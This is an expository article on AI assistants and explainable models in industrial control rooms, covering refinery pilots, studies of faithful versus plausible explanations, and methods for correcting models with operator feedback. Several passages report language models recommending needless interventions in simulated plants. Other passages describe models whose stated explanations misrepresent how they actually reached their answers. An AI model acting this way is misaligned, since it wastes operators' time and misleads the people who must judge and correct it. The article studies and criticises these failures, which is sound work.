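The best report from a working control room comes from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, though an engineer gave it at an event held by Honeywell, which supplied the software. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes the trial on a coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks into lighter products and solid coke. A forecasting model predicted drops in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and operators acted on at least two of its alerts. The refinery dropped another model, which predicted when to switch coke drums with 75% accuracy, because the decision also depended on conditions the model did not cover.

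The assistant's alarm guidance is closer to an explanation. It draws on past events, earlier responses and piping diagrams, and covers more than 300 measuring points on the coker. TotalEnergies' experts checked and approved the guidance, which reduces the risk of plausible but wrong advice during an alarm. The engineer, Thomas Klein, considers it most valuable for new operators. The refinery is still evaluating it and has given no figures on whether operators' responses have improved.

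Dow was less impressed by AVA, an assistant from the software company AspenTech that answers questions about model predictive control (MPC). Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* reports that Dow's specialists tried it on a couple of controllers and found that it added little to their existing screens. The company has not given it to operators because it costs too much for its present value. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, also expects less experienced staff to benefit most, but worries that they will carry out a recommendation without finding out why the unit is underperforming. These staff may also be the least able to notice the assistant's mistakes.

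Controlled tests with users are very small. *NuHF Claw* (2026) used a full simulator but only three graduate students to test an agent that helps nuclear operators follow procedures. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three staff members at a US national laboratory rated six answers from an assistant that draws on equipment manuals. Neither test is large enough to show whether such assistants improve decisions.

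Simulations without people reveal other problems. Alhazmi's test included 60 episodes, across four versions of the system, in which the right response was to do nothing. The language models intervened in 42 of them. Only one intervention led to a shutdown, but an advisory system that recommended needless action this often would take up operators' time and probably lose their trust.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares ways of checking a language model's proposals before a simulated plant carries them out. Without any agent, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. With the smallest of four language models and no checks, 13 did. Adding fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedures reduced the number to seven, while using a language model as judge instead resulted in 15. The difference between 13 and 15 could be chance, but the judge clearly did worse than the rules.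 Plant knowledge therefore helped here as a check on an opaque model, though it did not explain the model.

### Why a fluent account may be wrong

Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer quoted by Chemical Processing, recalls an operator who could not say why the feed to her unit had fallen, except that the advanced controller had cut it. An assistant that could correctly explain the cut would be very useful, but it would need to identify which limit had stopped the controller from using more feed.

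A language model without that information can still produce an answer. It generates text that is likely to follow the question and the material supplied with it. Because many descriptions of distillation columns mention flooding or a fouled condenser, the model may give one of these as the reason. Either could be a sensible guess and still be wrong, if the real reason is a pressure limit that someone had tightened. Heiko Claussen, AspenTech's chief AI technologist, says of a language model asked to explain a controller, "It's just making up something." AspenTech sells an alternative, but the problem he describes is real.

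A model's account of its own answer can be unfaithful too. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by arranging sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In a control room, an assistant might similarly favour the first procedure in its search results and justify the choice with a convincing account of the process.

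Developers can reduce the risk by leaving the calculation to other software and using the language model only to put the result into words. AspenTech says that AVA simulates possible changes, ranks them and links each suggestion to its simulation. A language model could similarly turn a multilevel flow model's list of causes into sentences, so that operators would not need to learn the flow model's notation. The sentences could still omit a condition or reverse a relationship, so the screen should also show the limit, reading or rule that each sentence depends on.

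Engineers can test an assistant's faithfulness in a simulator. They could let the pressure limit restrict the feed in one run and the purity limit in another, keep the rest of the plant as similar as possible, and ask the assistant each time why the feed is not higher. If the assistant gives the same reason twice, at least one of its answers does not describe what the controller did.

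## What should happen when the operator and the model disagree?

People most easily accept a false explanation when it agrees with what they already believe. Developers therefore face a dilemma whenever a model relies on sensors that operators consider unimportant. An explanation that shows those sensors is faithful to the model but may look wrong to the operators, while one that shows the sensors they would have chosen is plausible but may misrepresent the model.

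After their interviews about the flotation and digester forecasts, Zhang and colleagues leaned towards plausibility. They argued that showing operators the variables they consider essential gives them a basis for judging a forecast, even if the model weighs those variables differently.

### Familiar variables as a basis for judgement

The argument is somewhat persuasive. An operator can do little with an explanation that a Kappa forecast depends on a sensor they never look at, but they know how alkali, temperature and chip feed affect the pulp. If all three have been steady for eight hours and the model forecasts a jump to 34, the operator has reason to doubt the forecast, however the model produced it. One operator in the interviews expected to trust the dashboard more if it let crews compare variables the way they already do.

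But an ordinary trend chart allows the same check. Presenting familiar variables as the reasons for a forecast is a problem because the operator will assume that the model used them. Suppose the forecast of 34 depends mainly on a thermometer that has drifted. A faithful explanation would list the thermometer first, and an operator who knew about the drift would reject the forecast. If the screen listed alkali and chip feed instead, the operator would not see that the forecast depended on the faulty thermometer.

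Asking operators whether they like the explanation will not reveal this. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) points out that user studies can measure plausibility but not faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue and argues that users should first understand the steps a model took, then decide whether those steps are plausible. The problem also affects language-model assistants. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people found the models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

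### Experiments that separate the two

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations independently. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend or reject image-recognition models, all supposedly 97% accurate. Each explanation highlighted part of a picture, and the choice of part either made sense to an expert or did not. Each also came with a score for how faithfully it described the model, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95).

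The doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. The researchers made the students the experts on one of two butterfly tasks by teaching only them what to look for. In both cases, the experts' trust depended on whether the highlighted area matched what they knew, while the laypeople's trust tended to follow the faithfulness score. Only the experts' result was statistically significant throughout.

Experts were right to reject a model when a faithful explanation highlighted an irrelevant part of the picture, but they were wrong to judge models by the highlighted area even when the score indicated that this area had almost nothing to do with the model. The models and explanations were invented, and the experts were doctors rather than operators, but operators also know their subject well enough to make this mistake.

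In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated a deliberately misleading explanation that left both out and listed factors experts expected, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation as when they saw the model's actual rules.

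Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that such an explanation can reproduce every output of the model and still be misleading, because one correlated input can be substituted for another. This could happen in a plant with the earlier invented model, which forecasts 30 + 4a. As long as sensors a and b give the same reading, "30 + 4b" gives exactly the same forecasts. If sensor a then breaks, an operator who relies on this explanation will check b, find it working and accept a wrong forecast.

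In a small experiment on the value of making disagreement visible, Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, showed 17 students a model learning to sort tiny images by a rule the students knew. The model made the same predictions in all three sessions, and only the explanations differed.

| Explanations shown | Believed the model had learned the right rule | Believed it would classify correctly |
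|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 65% |
| Ended on the right rule | 65% | 77% |
| Never showed the right rule | 12% | 29% |

Without explanations, the students could not tell a model that had learned the rule from one that was right by chance. If the third session had shown plausible reasons instead of the actual ones, they would probably have trusted both models.

Faithful explanations can also affect how people act without affecting how much trust they report. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), users of an accurate model reported similar trust whether its explanations were truthful or random, but followed its advice more often when the explanations were truthful.

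These experiments support showing the model's actual inputs and keeping the operators' preferred variables in a separate panel, labelled as information about the process, so that operators still have what they need to judge the forecast. The screen should highlight differences between the two sets.

### Three reasons to disagree

The model may have learned a false shortcut. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case in which a neural network had to detect defective runs of a high-speed press that makes metal parts. The press is not a process plant, but it produces similar sensor curves. Its speed changes the forces on it without affecting the quality of the parts, but in the training data, normal and defective runs never had the same speed. The network therefore learned to rely on the parts of the curve that vary with speed. An expert on the press could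 see from the explanation that these parts of the curve should not matter.

In other cases the operator's rule is out of date. Suppose a mill's crew learned years ago that a change in the wood chips reaches the digester's outlet after four hours. The mill has since raised production from 80 to 100 tonnes an hour, so if the digester is as full as before, the chips now take 4 × 80/100 = 3.2 hours. A forecast with the correct delay will look too early to the crew, and changing the model to match their rule would make it worse.

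The operator and the model can also both be partly right when nobody has measured a relevant fact. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) cites a hospital model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real because patients with asthma had received better care, and the model had no information about care. In a pulp mill, the unmeasured fact might be the moisture of the chips. The model's forecast could be right for ordinary chips, while an operator who saw that it had rained correctly expects a different Kappa but overestimates the difference.

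### Finding out who is right

During the shift, the operator decides what to do, and can check for a broken sensor, ask for a laboratory sample ahead of schedule, or make a small change that will do little harm whichever side is right. Nobody has to settle which of the three cases applies before the shift ends, and the evidence needed to tell them apart takes longer to collect.

| Cause of the disagreement | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
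|---|---|---|
| False shortcut | The model fails when the suspicious sensor and the process stop moving together | Correct or retrain the model |
| Outdated rule | The rule fits the records up to a known change in equipment or production, but not after it | Tell the crew and update the training |
| Unmeasured fact | Similar sensor readings lead to different results, and a new measurement explains the difference | Install a sensor or let operators enter the fact |

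The press example shows how to test whether a network relies on a shortcut, in this case speed. On runs where speed no longer distinguished normal from defective operation, the network's balanced accuracy was only 66%. A network trained on normal and defective runs at the same speed reached 95%.

The plant also has to test operators' expectations, so it must record them before the result is known. The interface that Hashmati and colleagues designed with pulp operators would make this easy. An operator selects a stretch of the forecast, marks it as higher than expected, lower than expected or as expected, and can attach a comment or the relevant sensors. The software stores the remark with the forecast as it stood then.

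Suppose a mill records 40 disagreements, and the model turns out to be closer in 25 of them. If someone also noted the state of the chips, the mill might find that the model was closer in 22 of 25 cases with dry chips, and the operator in 12 of 15 with wet ones. It would then be more sensible to measure moisture than to conclude that operators should give way.

The mill also has to account for what the crew did. If the model forecasts a Kappa of 34 and the operator prevents it by adding alkali, a final value of 30 does not prove the forecast wrong. Engineers can limit scoring to cases where nobody intervened, but these will not be typical, because crews probably leave the process alone mostly when they consider it safe. A forecast that includes the planned action would allow a fairer comparison.

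Ross and colleagues offer a way to find informative cases in old records. They train a model, note which inputs it relied on most, and train another that has to avoid those inputs. They repeat this until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. This produces models that are about equally accurate for different reasons, and an expert can choose between them. The periods on which the models disagree are the most useful to review. In the invented plant, one model would use sensor a and another sensor b, and their predictions would differ only when the two sensors' readings had diverged.

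### How feedback can correct a model

An explanation alone will not fix a faulty model. Teso and Kersting proposed *explanatory interactive learning*, in which a person corrects the explanation as well as the answer. This matters most when the model is right for the wrong reasons, because only the explanation then needs correcting.

One way to use the correction is to change the quantity that training minimises, called the loss. Ross and colleagues introduced the following form, leaving out a standard term that keeps the model's weights small:

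loss = prediction error + λ · Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · e_nd)²

Here e_nd is the attribution of input d in example n, meaning how strongly that input affects the output. A_nd is 1 if an expert has marked the input as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of the expert's opinion relative to the data. Ross and colleagues used the slope of the model's output as the attribution and chose λ so that both parts of the loss were similar in size.

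In the invented model, the attributions are the coefficients of a and b. If an expert marks a as irrelevant while the two sensors move together, training changes the coefficients from (4, 0) to (0, 4) and the prediction error stays at zero. This is ideal if the expert is right, but if the expert is wrong, no one will be able to detect the mistake from the records.

The data can resist when no other sensor carries the same information. Suppose a varies with a standard deviation of 1, and its true coefficient is 4. Training then looks for the coefficient w that minimises

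(w − 4)² + λw²

The coefficient is w = 4/(1 + λ), so λ = 1 halves it to 2 and λ = 3 reduces it to 1. The prediction error rises as the coefficient shrinks, which is a sign to engineers that the expert may have marked a useful sensor.

### Counterexamples and time series

Teso and Kersting's own method, CAIPI, changes the training data instead of the loss function. When a person marks part of an input as irrelevant, the software makes several copies of the example, replaces that part with random values or values from other examples, and keeps the original label. A model trained on the copies learns that the part makes no difference. For a fault detector, engineers could copy a window of sensor data labelled "blocked filter" and replace the curve of an unrelated flow meter. With three marked sensors and five copies for each, one correction adds 15 examples.

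Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the correct label in training but was random in the test. Accuracy was 48% without corrections and 82% with one counterexample per picture. The corrections came from a simulated expert who never made a mistake. CAIPI works with any type of model, but borrowed curves can create impossible plant states, a weakness shared by some explanation methods. The model must also be able to express the right rule. In another test, the counterexamples had little effect on a model poorly suited to rules involving only a few inputs.

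Kraus and colleagues developed RioT (Right on Time) for time series. An expert marks the stretches of a curve that should not influence the model's output. RioT computes attributions with a version of integrated gradients, and the loss penalises attributions in the marked stretches. For a forecast, RioT averages the attributions over all future time steps.

Some shortcuts, such as the hum of a nearby motor, run through the whole signal, so the expert cannot isolate them by marking a stretch of time. RioT therefore also applies a Fourier transform, which splits the curve of attributions into frequencies, so that the expert can mark a frequency instead. The penalty then discourages the model from relying on the hum but still lets it use every moment of the signal.

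| Network for the metal press | Balanced accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 66% |
| Two regions marked | 78% |
| Four regions marked | 82% |
| Trained on data without the shortcut | 95% |

Feedback closed just over half of the gap. After the expert ruled out the first two regions, the explanations showed that the network still relied on other speed-dependent regions, so the expert had to mark more. With feedback, the results varied by five to six points between training runs, so the increase from 78% to 82% is uncertain. In a test on energy data with an artificial shortcut, RioT cut one model's forecasting error by 56%, but the error was still twice as high as without the shortcut.

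Feedback on only 5% of the examples helped RioT considerably, and performance fell only slightly when up to 10% of the feedback was wrong. Those errors were random, but a crew with an outdated rule would mark the same wrong place every time, which could do much more damage. Kraus and colleagues also tested only single curves and left data from several sensors to future work, so a digester would be a much harder case.

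### Checking the corrected model

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six correction methods on images and found that a corrected model can look better than it is. On handwritten digits with a misleading patch, Ross and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 79% to 99%. The model's attention to the patch fell from 23% to zero when measured with the explanation method used in training, but only from 60% to 32% when measured with a different method, LIME. Engineers should therefore check a correction with a second explanation method and with data in which the shortcut no longer works.

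Better accuracy does not prove the feedback was right. One of the six methods improved accuracy on the digits by about 18 points whether the feedback was correct or arbitrary. Another lost 22 points with arbitrary feedback. A plant could test for this by retraining the model once with the operators' marks and once with random ones.

Corrections can still be useful when accuracy stays the same. On real images of skin lesions, no method improved accuracy. But after the researchers penalised the use of coloured patches, a shortcut they already knew about, the explanations revealed a second shortcut they had not known about, the dark corners of some images.

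All these methods address the first kind of disagreement. They cannot supply a missing moisture reading, and they will build an outdated rule into the model if an operator insists on it.

### Who may change the model

In its basic form, CAIPI retrains the model after every correction. The EXPLAIN Project, whose feedback methods include CAIPI and RioT, found that retraining a complex model can take hours or days. By then another shift may be at work, and the operator who gave the feedback may never see its effect. Pulp operators told Hashmati and colleagues that they would tire of rating forecasts if only the AI benefited. They preferred to note a condition such as wet chips on the forecast graph, so that the forecast would update immediately and the model would be retrained later.

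Operators also label similar situations differently, depending on their experience. The EXPLAIN Project suggests combining feedback from several people, giving more weight to experienced operators, having experts review the feedback and, where necessary, accepting it only from qualified users. If five operators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time, but if they all learned the same outdated rule, the majority will be no better than one of them. Giving more weight to experience could make this worse, since the longest-serving operators are the most likely to have learned their rules on old equipment. It would be better to base the weights on a record of whose expectations came true and under which conditions.

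A label stating that feedback changes only future forecasts could reassure operators who fear that their feedback will disturb the process. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study also wanted to know how their feedback affected the model. But where AI moves the valves, the fear of disturbing the process is justified, because a retrained model may control the unit differently.

The EXPLAIN Project's plan allows users to trigger some retraining themselves, and its guidebook recommends clear procedures for handling feedback but doesn't assign the final decision to anyone. Many plants already have a suitable procedure called management of change, in which engineers assess changes to equipment or controls before anyone makes them. An operator could propose a correction, a process engineer could check it against the physics and the maintenance records, and a data specialist could retrain a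 copy of the model. The copy would run alongside the old model, without controlling anything, until enough disagreements had occurred to compare the two. The unit's manager would then approve or reject the copy, and the plant would keep the old model in case the new one performed worse.
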